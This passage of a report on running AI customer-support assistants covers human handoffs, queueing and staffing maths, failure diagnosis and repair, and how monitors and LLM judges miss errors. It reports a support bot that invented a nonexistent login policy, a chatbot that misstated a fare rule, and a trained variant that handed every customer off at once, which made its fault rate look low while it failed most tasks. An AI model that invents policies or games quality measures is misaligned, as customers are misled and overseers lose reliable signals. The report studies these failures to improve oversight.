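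Workers' lower share of rounds after emotional transfers is weak evidence of low effort, because the share would also fall if the transfer came later. A round is one exchange between the customer and the AI or worker. From the averages, the AI seems to have handled about seven rounds before an emotional transfer and about three before a technical one. Workers then handled nearly the same number, 5.1 rounds after emotional transfers and 5.5 after technical ones. The one-second difference in delay between the groups is also within the margin of error.

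The 11% drop in messages and the drop in proactive behavior are more convincing. A language model labeled workers as proactive if they, for example, volunteered an explanation or followed up, and its labels closely matched people's on a sample. Workers also asked for less information and offered less specific solutions after emotional transfers, though they showed about as much empathy.

Lower effort may still not have caused the bad results. A worker who takes over after seven rounds may have fewer questions left to ask. Some customers may have been angry about a correct refusal, which left no solution to offer. Payment problems also made up 58% of emotional transfers but 41% of technical ones, and the effort figures don't adjust for this difference. Nobody asked the workers whether they had given up.

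Pay could also have reduced effort. Workers normally received a bonus for quality, but for chats suitable for the AI they were paid by volume alone, regardless of who finished them. A worker with three chats open therefore had a reason to put more effort into the ones with a bonus. This rule applied to every kind of transfer from the AI, so it can't explain the whole difference between them, but it may have mattered most when the chat was hard to repair.

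A bigger problem is that the researchers matched chats that were similar at the start, but then grouped the AI's chats by what happened later. In an emotional transfer, the customer by definition became upset, while the customer in the matching chat may not have. The comparison would probably make these transfers look bad even if the worker did everything right. Workers may also have chosen to take over chats they thought they could save, which would make early intervention look more effective than it is.

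Random assignment supports the overall results but not the comparison between early and late transfers. To test timing directly, Alibaba could have made the frustration detector react sooner in a random half of chats and compared the two halves, including chats without a transfer.

The AI system also dates from 2024. A newer one could probably handle more requests without technical help, but that would not necessarily mean customers would rate it as highly as a person.

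### How long customers wait for a specialist

Early transfers don't help if the customer then waits in a queue. Suppose the invented retailer's assistant transfers 100 customers in its busiest hour and each takes a specialist nine minutes. That makes 900 minutes, or 15 hours, of work in that hour. Fifteen specialists would have just enough time if customers arrived at even intervals, but customers arrive in bursts, and the time specialists spend idle between bursts can't be used later when a queue forms.

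Call centers often estimate the wait with the Erlang C formula. Let A be the work arriving per hour, measured in hours, and c the number of specialists. Then:

X = (Aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − A)

chance of waiting = X / (X + Σₖ Aᵏ / k!)

mean wait = chance of waiting × handling time / (c − A)

The sum covers every whole number k from 0 to c − 1, and c! means c × (c − 1) × … × 1. With 16 specialists, 73% of customers wait, and the mean wait across all customers is 0.73 × 9 / 1, or about 6.6 minutes. With 20 specialists, a 25% increase, only 16% wait, and the mean falls by more than 95%, to 0.16 × 9 / 5, or about 17 seconds.

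The same effect works in reverse when transfers increase:

| Transfers an hour | Mean wait with 16 specialists | Mean wait with 20 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 110 | Queue keeps growing | 49 seconds |
| 120 | Queue keeps growing | 2.5 minutes |
| 130 | Queue keeps growing | 16 minutes |

Sixteen specialists can finish about 107 conversations an hour, so if 110 arrive each hour, the queue grows until the rush ends. A slightly more sensitive alarm could raise transfers to that level, as could an outage that stops the assistant from looking up orders. A team that changes its transfer threshold to save money therefore also has to recalculate the wait.

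*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI systems, likewise links transfer rules to staffing. It also compares the wait for a reviewer with the time left to undo an action. If the retailer's assistant needs approval to cancel an order that ships in five minutes, a specialist who is free in seven minutes will be too late. Under SARC's rule, the software must treat the action as refused if nobody can review it in time. That prevents an unauthorized cancellation, but the customer may receive a parcel she didn't want.

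Small time savings matter most when staff are almost fully occupied. If better summaries shortened nine-minute conversations by 3%, as in Airbnb's overall result, each would take 16 seconds less. That would reduce the mean wait from 6.6 to 3.8 minutes with 16 specialists, but by only about five seconds with 20.

Skill routing can make customers wait longer. If the retailer splits its 20 specialists into two teams of ten, one for refunds and one for deliveries, and each receives half the transfers, the mean wait rises from 17 to 66 seconds because customers sometimes wait for one team while the other is free. But if the specialists' extra knowledge cuts each conversation to eight minutes, the mean wait is about 25 seconds and the customer finishes sooner overall. The retailer could also let each team help the other when its own queue is empty.

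Larger teams need proportionally fewer spare people. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites the square-root staffing principle, a 1981 result by Halfin and Whitt. In its usual form, the number of spare staff should grow with the square root of the work. The retailer has five spare specialists for 15 hours of work, a team of 20. If the work doubled to 30 hours, it would need about seven spare specialists, for a team of 37 rather than 40.

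These waits are estimates from a formula that assumes random arrivals, a steady average rate, workers who serve one customer at a time and no customers giving up. Alibaba's workers handled several chats at once, which can shorten the queue but slow each reply. Customers who leave without getting help also shorten the queue.

Other models let the company adjust the chatbot and the staff together. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) does this during operation, using software that learns how well the chatbot and the staff perform while it allocates the staff's time. Dada and colleagues' model suggests that a company adding a chatbot may sometimes do better to keep its employees and give them more time for difficult problems than to reduce its staff. That result comes from calculations with assumed wages and training costs, so it shows a possibility rather than what companies actually do.

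### Dedicated supervisors or mixed roles

The retailer also has to decide who supervises the assistant's chats. One group of specialists could do this full time, or all specialists could supervise some chats while handling other customers, as they do at Alibaba.

Wang and colleagues think dedicated supervisors might notice trouble sooner and step in more willingly. But spending their days with customers the assistant had already frustrated could exhaust them, and they might lose the skills that come from handling problems from beginning to end. The experiment didn't test these claims, since it had no group of dedicated supervisors and didn't measure stress or skill.

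The experiment gives an idea of how concentrated unpleasant chats would become for a dedicated supervisor. Emotional transfers were 8.6% of the supervised AI chats, which were about 6% of the work. A worker with a mixed role would therefore get one emotional transfer in roughly every 200 chats, while a dedicated supervisor with the same mix of AI chats would get one in every 12, plus any upset customers among the chats she took over herself.

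Some indirect evidence supports the concern about skills. Ni and colleagues cite 2022 research by Dell'Acqua, who found that people often put in less effort as their AI tools improve, which he called "falling asleep at the wheel". A supervisor who watches an assistant answer correctly all morning could easily miss the one wrong answer. That is a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill, but in either case the company would see a supervisor step in too late.

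The main evidence for mixed roles is the 0.091-point rise in ratings for the supervising workers' other chats. Wang and colleagues think the AI freed up workers' attention for these chats. The workers switched away from each one slightly less often and spent about six seconds less away from it, out of roughly 200. That seems a small change to explain higher ratings, and the number of chats they had open at once didn't fall. The quality bonus could also explain the rise. It still applied to these chats but not to the AI's, so workers may have shifted their effort to the chats that could earn it.

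Even so, the gain applied to about 94% of the workers' chats, which is why average ratings across all chats didn't fall. A company whose assistant starts most of its chats couldn't count on the same result, because far fewer other chats would benefit.

A mixed role with short supervising shifts looks like a reasonable starting point for the retailer. A few specialists at a time could supervise the assistant's chats for two hours and then return to ordinary customers, which would limit their exposure to angry customers and keep them in practice. The retailer should pay the same quality bonus for a rescued chat as for any other. It could also compare shift lengths by how early supervisors step in, how many customers return and how many specialists quit.

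## From a group of failures to a fix, and how long it takes

A specialist's correction helps one customer. To stop a fault for everyone, someone has to change the assistant, and most teams will have more clusters than people to work on them. Starting with the biggest cluster seems natural, but these invented examples from the retailer show the problem with it:

| Cluster | Cases a day | Harm per case | Harm a day | Days of work to fix | Daily harm prevented per day of work |
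|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks twice for an order number | 120 | $2 | $240 | 8 | $30 |
| Wrong opening hours | 60 | $3 | $180 | 2 | $90 |
| Wrong refund deadline | 20 | $30 | $600 | 1 | $600 |
| Shows another customer's address | 0.1 | $5,000 | $500 | 5 | $100 |

The refund fault is the third most frequent and the address leak is the least frequent. But fixing the refund fault prevents the most harm per day of work, followed by fixing the address leak, while fixing the most frequent fault prevents the least.

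The software in *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which retrains small language models on their own failures, records each cluster's size and whether training could fix it. Harm is harder to record because somebody has to estimate it, and rough bands such as "annoying", "costly" and "serious" may work just as well as finer estimates. Size is also an uncertain measure of how common a failure is, because a cluster contains only flagged conversations.

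Some faults should get attention regardless of how many conversations they affect. The address leak happens once every ten days, so a cluster of ten would take 100 days to form even if the software flagged every case. The retailer needs a short list of serious harms, such as exposing private data or paying the wrong person, and a rule that a single confirmed case of any of them goes straight to an engineer.

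In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe how the food-delivery company Meituan leaves room for rare failures. Meituan can review only some conversations in detail, so it chooses the most suspicious ones, some borderline ones, and a sample of those that are rare or look harmless. When it later trains its model on the confirmed failures, it typically keeps at most two examples of a transfer mistake that recurs in nearly the same form.

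### Finding the part that failed

A reviewer who opens the traces in a cluster should follow each answer through the assistant in order, because an early mistake can make every later step look wrong. The common faults leave different evidence:

| Fault | What the reviewer finds | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated document | No current document has the answer, or an old one contradicts it | Write, edit or delete a document |
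| Wrong document ranked first | The search found the right document but placed it too low | Retrain the ranker, the model that sorts search results |
| Right document misread | The right document is at the top, but the reply contradicts it | Clarify the document or the prompt, or fine-tune the model |
| Rule not applied | The customer's records match a company rule that the reply ignores | Enforce the rule in program code |
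| Needless clarification | The assistant had enough information but asked anyway | Add examples to the prompt, limit the questions, or fine-tune the model |

The refund fault fits two rows. The corrected policy page exists, but the old article ranks above it for some questions. Retraining the ranker might lower the old article's rank, but deleting the article is quicker and prevents it from rising again.

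An engineer can test a suspected cause by replaying the question with one thing changed. If the chatbot answers the boots question with "14 days" once the old article is out of the collection, the article was the cause. Meituan's system changes the model, the instructions and the tools separately where possible. If it can't isolate the cause, it records the cause as unknown or lists several. Testing one change at a time matters because changes often happen together. If the retailer had updated its model in the same week as its refund policy, an engineer could easily have blamed the model update.

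The reviewer may also find that the assistant did nothing wrong. Jiang and colleagues include mistakes by the judge among their possible causes, and the remedy is to discard the label and correct the judge. They also warn against training a model to work around a broken part. For example, if a payment tool reported pending refunds as paid, a model trained to read "paid" as "pending" would give wrong answers once the tool was repaired. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support assistant for supercomputer users that avoids this problem because each failure goes to whoever is responsible for the failing part.

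### Choosing a fix

Editing a document usually takes less work than other fixes, and the change is easy to read and undo. It can be harder to learn that a document is missing. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues compared notes that support staff made during a case with notes made afterward. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the notes about missing knowledge that staff made during the case and 63.9% of those made afterward. Timing made little difference to the other labels staff recorded.

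A change to the prompt takes effect just as quickly, but it can alter conversations unrelated to the fault. Software can draft such changes. In *SkillForge* (2026), language models analyzed failures in five cloud-support scenarios and rewrote the assistant's instructions, and scores on the paper's stricter measure rose by 9 to 12 percentage points over three rounds.

A hard rule in code is more dependable. The retailer's software could compare any return deadline in a draft reply with the current policy and block a mismatch. A crude version would also block correct statements about exchanges if those still had a 30-day limit.

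Training is slower and works best on a narrow task. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA replaced the large model that routed employees' questions in its internal assistant with a fine-tuned one about a tenth of the size. The smaller model was 96% accurate and cut the delay by 70%.

Training the model that writes the replies can improve one quality and worsen another. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the replies that staff preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its score for citing the right sources fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they used only preferred replies that staff had also adopted, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but the citation score rose to 0.137.

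### A ranker that put the right answer too low

Diagnosing a group of failures can keep a company from fixing the wrong part of its chatbot. For example, in the assistant that Wu and colleagues built for a financial platform, the search nearly always found the right entry, but the ranker often placed another above it.

The search merges three lists, one from matching words and two from comparing meanings. Each entry *d* gets a score:

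score(d) = Σ weight of the list / (40 + position of d in the list)

The weights are 1.05 for the word list, 0.85 for similarity to the entry's title and 1.00 for similarity to its description. An entry that is first in the word list but missing from the others scores 1.05/41, or about 0.026, while one that is tenth in all three scores 2.9/50, or 0.058. The formula favors entries that rank well in several lists. This is good for making a shortlist but doesn't reliably put the best entry first.

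After the merge, the right entry came first for about 42% of the 309 past queries used in the diagnosis. The ranker raised that to 56%. The language model then read the top 20 entries and chose the right one for 81% of the queries. Using a different language model barely helped, so the researchers turned to the ranker.

They trained it on 492 past queries, each with one right entry and seven plausible wrong ones that the search had also returned. They first removed 14 queries with unreliable labels. The ranker also learned to imitate relevance scores from a larger "teacher" model, partly to preserve its general ability. It appeared to keep that ability, as its average score on six public ranking tests rose slightly, from 66.09 to 66.58. Training without the teacher lowered the average to 65.62.

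On 37 queries held out of training, the new ranker put the right entry first for 28, up from 21 (75.68%, up from 56.76%). Chance would produce a difference that large less than 2% of the time if the ranker gained seven queries and lost none, but over 6% of the time if it gained nine and lost two. The study reports only the totals, so the actual gains and losses are unknown. A larger test is more convincing. In 409 customer turns from a separate set of 200 conversations, the right entry came first in 79.2% of turns, up from 69.4%.

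The gain for customers was smaller because the language model had already been rescuing many badly ranked entries:

| Change | Conversations right, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original ranker and language model | 173 |
| Retrained ranker | 177 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 181 |
| Both | 185 |

The fine-tuning used 117 pairs of better and worse decisions from past failures. Nearly half taught the model to ask a question instead of choosing an entry that was too narrow, and 26 taught it not to ask when a suitable entry was available. Better decisions increased the number of successful conversations by eight, and better ranking increased it by four, even though the diagnosis had pointed to the ranker. Wu and colleagues don't claim that either difference is statistically significant.

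Editing the prompt had also helped, without any training. On 200 earlier conversations, three rounds of changes raised the share entirely right from 79.0% to 83.5%. Almost all of the gain came from the first round, when the team told the model to prefer direct matches. But the team wrote the changes while studying failures in the same conversations, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

In reviewed samples of 1,508 conversations from each system, the new assistant's accuracy after launch was 10.5 percentage points higher than the older system's. The difference is too large to be chance, but customers reached the two systems by different routes rather than by random assignment. The systems also differed in much more than the ranker, so the comparison supports the new assistant as a whole but doesn't show how much any one repair contributed.

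### PRISM and failures to follow procedure

Some assistants know the right answer but carry out the steps badly. Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026), in *PRISM*, studied 35 assistants on the platform of their employer, Yellow.ai. Before any repairs, the failures in simulated conversations fell into four classes:

| Failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a required tool call | 34% | Continues without checking the customer's identity |
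| Jumping to the end | 28% | Transfers the customer without trying the self-service steps |
| Breaking a stated rule | 22% | Reveals the names of internal variables |
| Doing steps in the wrong order | 16% | Asks why the customer is canceling before checking whether she can |

PRISM repairs the prompt in a loop:

1. A language model turns the company's written requirements into test conversations, each with conditions for passing and prepared results for every tool.
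2. Software sends the assistant the customer's lines and supplies the prepared results when it calls a tool.
3. GPT-4.1 judges whether the conversation meets every condition.
4. A model finds the part of the prompt responsible for each failure and rewrites only that part, usually 20 to 50 lines. The tests then run again.

An earlier version rewrote the whole prompt each time. This often fixed the failing tests but broke others that had passed, so repeated rewrites made little progress.

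Assistants had 52 tests on average, and 97% of the assistants, which would be 34 of 35, eventually passed all of their tests. But in the breakdown by number of tests, two groups are below 100%, so at least two assistants must not have passed all of theirs.

The median time to produce a working prompt fell from 2.1 days by hand to 27 minutes with PRISM. Engineers working by hand stopped when they were satisfied, while PRISM stopped when its own tests passed. Both times are for writing a new prompt, not fixing a fault in a live one.

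To catch live faults, PRISM reran every assistant's tests daily for three weeks. Of 735 runs, 728 had no failures, which the paper calls "99% production reliability". The figure counts simulated test runs, not customer conversations. In the other seven runs, across four assistants, some previously passing tests failed, and PRISM repaired all the failures within 24 hours. An operator reviews each repaired prompt before release, but it isn't clear whether the 24 hours include that review.

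Chaitanya and Gundakaram attribute the seven failures to gradual changes in the language model's behavior. Some may have happened by chance, because a model can answer the same test differently on different days. They don't mention rerunning failed tests before repairing the prompt. PRISM would probably also miss the refund fault, since it would use prepared results in place of the old article.

### Testing a fix before release

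The simplest replay test sends stored customer messages to the changed assistant. It should include messages from both successful and failed conversations. If an engineer at the retailer told the assistant to answer every question about deadlines with "14 days", the refund conversations would all pass, and only a replay of exchange questions would reveal the new mistake.

Some of the failed conversations should stay hidden from whoever writes the fix. An engineer who has studied ten examples can easily write an instruction that works for those ten but fails when customers word the same question differently.

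Replaying a whole conversation is harder, because the customer's next stored message responded to the old reply. If the new assistant asks a different question, a stored answer like "Yes, the black ones" may make no sense. Meituan avoids this by using a simulated customer and a simulated order system, which it runs through 559 cases drawn from current policy. If a parcel is marked as delivered, the simulated customer finds out only if the assistant looks it up and tells her. A refund counts only if the order system carried it out, whatever the assistant said.

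One of Meituan's experiments shows why a team needs more than one score. Jiang and colleagues tried several ways to train a model on a few hundred repaired decisions, and one produced a model that handed customers to a person in the first turn. Inspectors found faults in 1.88% of its conversations, slightly fewer than the 1.97% for the version Meituan released, because an assistant that hands over at once has little chance to do anything wrong. But it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the released version. A retailer that tracked only its failure clusters would have seen them shrink and concluded that the training had worked.

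The released version scored highest of four variants on the same 559 cases, so its score is probably a little too high. Testing it on new cases would give a fairer estimate.

Once a fix works, the team can add a permanent check for the old fault. Dar describes checks that fail if the same pattern appears again, and a coding assistant can write them from the record of the repair. The retailer's check might look for any reply that gives 30 days as the refund limit.

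In a staged release, the new version serves a small share of customers while the old one serves the rest. Because both run at once, a holiday rush or a courier strike affects both and is less likely to skew the comparison. A staged release can also reveal problems that offline tests miss. Meituan's first round of retraining cut the share of simulated conversations with a fault from 6.42% to 4.35%, but the new model's customer satisfaction went from 4.6 points below that of the existing assistant, GPT-5.4, to 8.0 points below. By the fifth round the new model was 1.7 points ahead, a difference that could be chance. Meituan requires human approval for each release and keeps the previous version available.

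When a fix is released to only a small share of conversations, it takes time to confirm that a rare fault has gone. If the retailer gave the new version 10% of its conversations, the refund fault would appear there twice a day at its old rate. If software flagged a quarter of those cases, the team would need about six days without a flag to be 95% confident that the fault was less frequent than before. Searching the new traces for the old article's ID would be much faster.

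### How long a correction takes

The time from the first misled customer to a released fix has six parts: detection, grouping, diagnosis, repair, testing and release. For a rare fault, grouping can take longer than the other five parts combined.

Suppose a cluster needs ten flagged conversations, the same minimum that Oracle's system uses. A detector that catches most bad conversations may still catch only a quarter of the refund cases, because many of those customers leave content. Then:

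customers affected before the cluster forms = 10 / 0.25 = 40

The cluster takes an average of 40 cases to form, though the number will usually vary by chance between about 25 and 60. At 20 cases a day, the average wait is two days, and at two a day it is 20 days.

The other stages depend on the fix. This invented timetable compares the refund fault with another fault that is just as common but requires a retrained ranker:

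| Stage | Days, deleting an article | Days, retraining the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 1 |
| Grouping | 2 | 2 |
| Diagnosis | 1 | 2 |
| Repair | 1 | 10 |
| Testing | 1 | 3 |
| Release | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 7 | 25 |
| Customers affected | 140 | 500 |

If the refund fault occurred only twice a day, it would take 25 days to correct but affect only 50 customers in that time. A team that reports only days would think it had done worse on the rarer fault, so it should also report the number of customers affected. Faster editing would hardly help, because the team spends 20 of the 25 days waiting for the cluster to form. Flagging half the cases instead of a quarter would save ten days.

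When a specialist reports a failure, diagnosis can begin without waiting for more examples. The specialist who corrects the date for the man who remembered "14 days" has already found the fault. If she can send the trace to an editor with one click, diagnosis can start that afternoon, with one example instead of ten.

The times that companies give in these studies cover only parts of this process, and none measures how long customers kept getting a wrong answer after the first customer got it. Zhao and colleagues report that Airbnb cut its retraining cycle from three months to weeks. From July 30 to October 5, 2026, Meituan put new versions of the model into service 7 to 25 days apart, so a failure that needed retraining had to wait at least until the next version. The 24 hours in PRISM are counted from a failed simulation, and Wu and colleagues give no repair times. *AskALCF* measured improvements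 in controlled experiments, but no approved change to its documents had yet reached the live assistant.

A company can use its own traces to work out how long a problem took to find and fix. Once it knows the cause, it can search backward for the first affected conversation and compare that date with the dates of the first flag, the diagnosis and the release of the fix.

### Limiting the harm in the meantime

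A team can stop a fault from affecting customers while it prepares the repair. In the ranker example, the fault has affected 100 customers by the end of diagnosis on day five. If left running, it would affect another 400 before the release.

If a fault began with a new version of the assistant, going back to the previous version is often the fastest fix. That wouldn't help with the refund fault, because the older version would search the same documents. Normally the retailer could remove the old article. If the article also explains exchanges and its owner needs a week to rewrite it, the retailer could meanwhile disable the refund topic, use a fixed answer or transfer customers who ask about refunds to a person.

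Disabling the topic makes the assistant decline all refund questions and link to the policy page. This takes minutes to set up and needs no extra staff. But it affects all 500 of the day's refund conversations to protect 20 customers, and some people will give up instead of reading the policy.

A fixed answer is a prewritten reply that the software sends whenever a customer asks about the refund deadline. Here it would state the 14-day limit and link to the policy. This suits a simple fact, but it would work less well for the scarf customer, who had no receipt and needed more than a date. The software also has to recognize the question. The coat customer asked when her refund would arrive, so she wouldn't get the fixed answer, and the chatbot might still tell her that her late return was on time.

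Each forced transfer to a specialist costs $7.50, including the cost of specialists' errors, so transferring all 500 refund conversations would cost $3,750 a day to prevent $600 of harm. It could also overwhelm the specialists. If a tenth of those conversations came in the busiest hour, transfers in that hour would rise from 100 to 150, but 20 specialists can finish only about 133. A narrower trigger could transfer only the conversations in which the search returned the old article. If there were 40 of those a day, transferring them would cost $300.

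For the refund deadline, the retailer should probably combine the fixed answer with the narrow transfer, which would pass customers like the one with the coat to a person. Both need an owner and an end date. If the retailer changes its refund period again and nobody remembers the fixed answer, the assistant will keep telling customers "14 days".

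## Failures that the monitoring misses

Staff at the invented retailer can't remove an article or write a fixed answer until someone notices the fault. In the refund case, the fault came to light because one customer happened to remember his order confirmation. Most monitoring depends on customer reactions like his or on software that reads the text of conversations, and some failures leave no sign in either the reactions or the text.

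### Wrong answers that customers believe

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls a failure visible if the user corrects the AI, repeats the request or gets annoyed, as with the man who remembered "14 days". A failure is invisible if the answer was wrong or inadequate and the user didn't react, as with the boots customer. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) lists several kinds of invisible failure, including hers, in which the AI confidently states something false and the user accepts it.

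A language model assigned the labels in the first study, so it may have missed some of these failures for the same reasons LLM judges do.

A better remedy is for the company to test the assistant every day, using software that asks it questions and compares its answers with the current policy. One question about refunds would probably miss the retailer's fault, but 75 differently worded ones would be about as likely to reveal it as 75 random refund conversations, if the questions resemble what customers write.

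Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* reports that outsiders testing Olive, the Australian supermarket chain's assistant, found wrong prices for basic items. Customers had already complained that Olive talked about its "mother". Those remarks apparently came from scripts several years old, which ran when someone typed what looked like a birth date. Testing the language model alone would have missed them, because the model didn't write them.

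### Air Canada's fare rule and Cursor's login policy

On November 11, 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that people who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page that said so. Moffatt booked flights to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the reduction on November 17. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, describes the dispute in its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

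A monitor would have found a clear answer, an official link and no complaint. An LLM judge could have detected that the answer contradicted the linked page if it had been given that page. Moffatt's behavior would have been less useful for detecting the failure. He applied for the refund six days after the chat, within a seven-day retrial period, but he used a form that a chat log wouldn't contain. Eighty-nine days after the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". If the airline had deleted its chats after 30 days, the main evidence by then would have been Moffatt's screenshot.

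Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this, holding that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada weakened its case by not producing the contract terms it relied on.

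The second case involved an invented policy. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that switching between devices logged them out. Customers who contacted support got an email from "Sam" saying that this was expected under a new login policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that the policy didn't exist and that Sam was a bot. A user's posts on Reddit and Hacker News spread the story, and some customers said they had canceled their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell then acknowledged the wrong answer and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

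Each reply would have looked like a plausible answer to a technical question. A check that requires a source for every stated policy could have flagged it, since no document contained this policy. Grouping messages by topic might also have revealed a sudden rise in complaints about logouts, which would have pointed to the bug that the bot's explanation made look deliberate.

The boots answer would pass the source check because the old help article supports it. To catch all three errors, a company has to check that a source exists, that the answer agrees with any page it links to, and that the source is current.

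### Callers who give up

Patients in South Yorkshire described similar gaps in an AI receptionist called Emma, which answers the phone at some doctors' surgeries. Emma asks why the patient is calling and writes a request for staff to read, but doesn't make medical decisions. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report from a local patient watchdog, describes a woman in serious pain who needed to see someone that day. The system kept repeating itself and couldn't understand her. She ended up in tears, was told to go to the emergency department, and hung up, but the call counts as answered in the figures the surgery receives.

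Judith Butterfield, a 71-year-old recovering from a stroke, tried several times to book an appointment, but Emma, the surgery's AI receptionist, couldn't understand her speech. She eventually registered with another practice, according to Digital Trends' *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. The surgery has since stopped using the system. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* reports that another patient hung up without booking.

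Healthwatch Doncaster says that almost nobody counts the people who give up. These patients may never appear in complaint figures, but their calls could leave traces, such as repeated requests for a name or a call that ends without a completed request. A surgery could count such calls and phone a random sample of the patients back.

Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, says that more than 90% of patients report an improvement and that callers can ask for a member of staff at any time, according to The Next Web. The first claim could be true even if Emma fails some patients badly, especially if those who hung up never answered the survey. People mostly contact the watchdog when something has gone wrong, so its evidence shows what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

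### Languages and groups that detectors handle badly

Problems with the Yorkshire accent were the most common complaint to Healthwatch Doncaster. When Emma doesn't recognize a word, it may ask the caller to spell it with a phonetic alphabet ("M for Mike"). This reduces the risk of mixing up medicines, but few patients know the alphabet, and those with strong accents or less common names are most likely to need it. Patients without a smartphone or internet access can't use any link the system sends.

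Detectors can have the same weakness, since they often rely on the same kinds of language software. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites earlier research showing that language models can label text less accurately in languages other than English. Suppose 500 of the retailer's daily customers write in a second language, and its detector works much less well for them:

| | Main language | Second language |
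|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 9,500 | 500 |
| Bad conversations | 360 | 40 |
| Bad conversations flagged | 306 | 14 |
| Share of bad ones flagged | 85% | 35% |
| True failure rate | 3.8% | 8.0% |
| Failure rate counting only flagged cases | 3.2% | 2.8% |

The detector still catches 80% of bad conversations overall, so the average looks fine. The assistant fails the second group twice as often as the first, but the figures from flagged cases make it appear to serve the second group slightly better. Reviewers who know the language would probably find the difference by reading 500 random conversations from each group.

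Surgeries can also keep a list of phone numbers that go straight to a person. Practice managers told Healthwatch Doncaster that the list was among their most valuable tools. But hardly any patients knew about it, and some surgeries accepted requests for it only by email or online form. When a company uses such a list, the hardest conversations no longer appear in the assistant's records, so the failure rate will fall even if the assistant hasn't improved.

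### Rare faults and late harm

For a fault as rare as the retailer's address leak, ordinary code could compare every address in a reply with those on the customer's account and block the reply the first time one didn't match. But someone would have to anticipate the danger to write that check.

Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* reports that the hardware chain Bunnings had to strengthen the safeguards on its assistant after the assistant gave instructions for replacing an extension-cord plug. Unlicensed customers cannot legally do this work in Queensland. Monitoring based on customer frustration would have missed the failure because the customer got a complete answer. Safety and legal specialists could write questions to test for dangers like this before a chatbot is released.

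When harm appears only after a chat has ended, a company can start from the harm and search for the chat that may have caused it. When the warehouse rejects the boots customer's return, software could look for earlier chats in which she asked about returns and send them to a reviewer. This would work even if she never connected the rejection with the assistant. Air Canada could have linked refund forms to chats in the same way. The company can do this only while it still has the record of the chat.

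### Judges that repeat the assistant's mistakes

An LLM judge can miss an error because it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared judges' verdicts with known correct answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers correct when their own answers were the same. The effect was greatest for models from the judge's own provider or family. A company that runs a provider's small model and grades it with the same provider's large one can therefore expect the grades to be too high.

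A judge from another provider may help less than it seems. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and the study doesn't establish the cause. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found strong links between the errors of accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers.

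In their main group of ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula shows what this does to a panel of *n* judges with average correlation *r*:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.21, ten judges are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent ones, which matches the study's figure. Even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8 independent ones. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the calculation ignored shared errors.

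Suppose the retailer uses two judges, each of which misses 20% of bad conversations. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 16 of the day's 400 bad conversations. If their misses had a correlation of 0.21, both would miss about 29. Reviewing the conversations on which the judges disagree would not find these, because both judges missed them.

Switching to another kind of software may not solve this either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested decision models, which choose from fixed answers. Large language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model made confidently, even when they were allowed to reason at greater length. Some of these apparent errors may reflect unwritten habits or disagreements among the human raters, but the study can't separate the possible causes.

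People have to label some conversations for each combination of assistant and judge, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends. Even ten independent judges could not catch the refund fault without access to the current policy.

### Reviewers who trust the label or have too little time

Human labels are a weaker check if reviewers see the software's verdict first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 paid online workers who labeled text on subjective questions, some of whom saw labels suggested by a language model. Those who saw the suggestions weren't faster, but they were more confident and adopted many of the suggested labels. When the researchers used the resulting labels to grade the model, its F1 score rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels.

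The retailer could easily create the same problem. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, its detector would flag 32 of the 40 bad ones and 48 good ones. If reviewers accepted a quarter of the false alarms and half of the missed failures, their results would look like this:

| | Careful reviewers | Reviewers influenced by the label |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations marked bad | 32 of 80 | 44 of 80 |
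| Unflagged conversations marked bad | 8 | 4 |
| Apparent precision | 40% | 55% |
| Apparent recall | 80% | 92% |

When reviewers see the detector's label before deciding, the detector looks much better even though it hasn't changed. The simplest remedy is to hide the label until the reviewer has decided, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did for labels describing the people who wrote a text. Showing the label afterward is still useful, because the model in that study sometimes found examples that people had overlooked. *Double Triangle Annotation* instead shows reviewers two conflicting outputs, so they have no single suggestion to approve. This seems less suited to silent failures, because when two models make the same mistake, there is no conflict for the reviewer to resolve.

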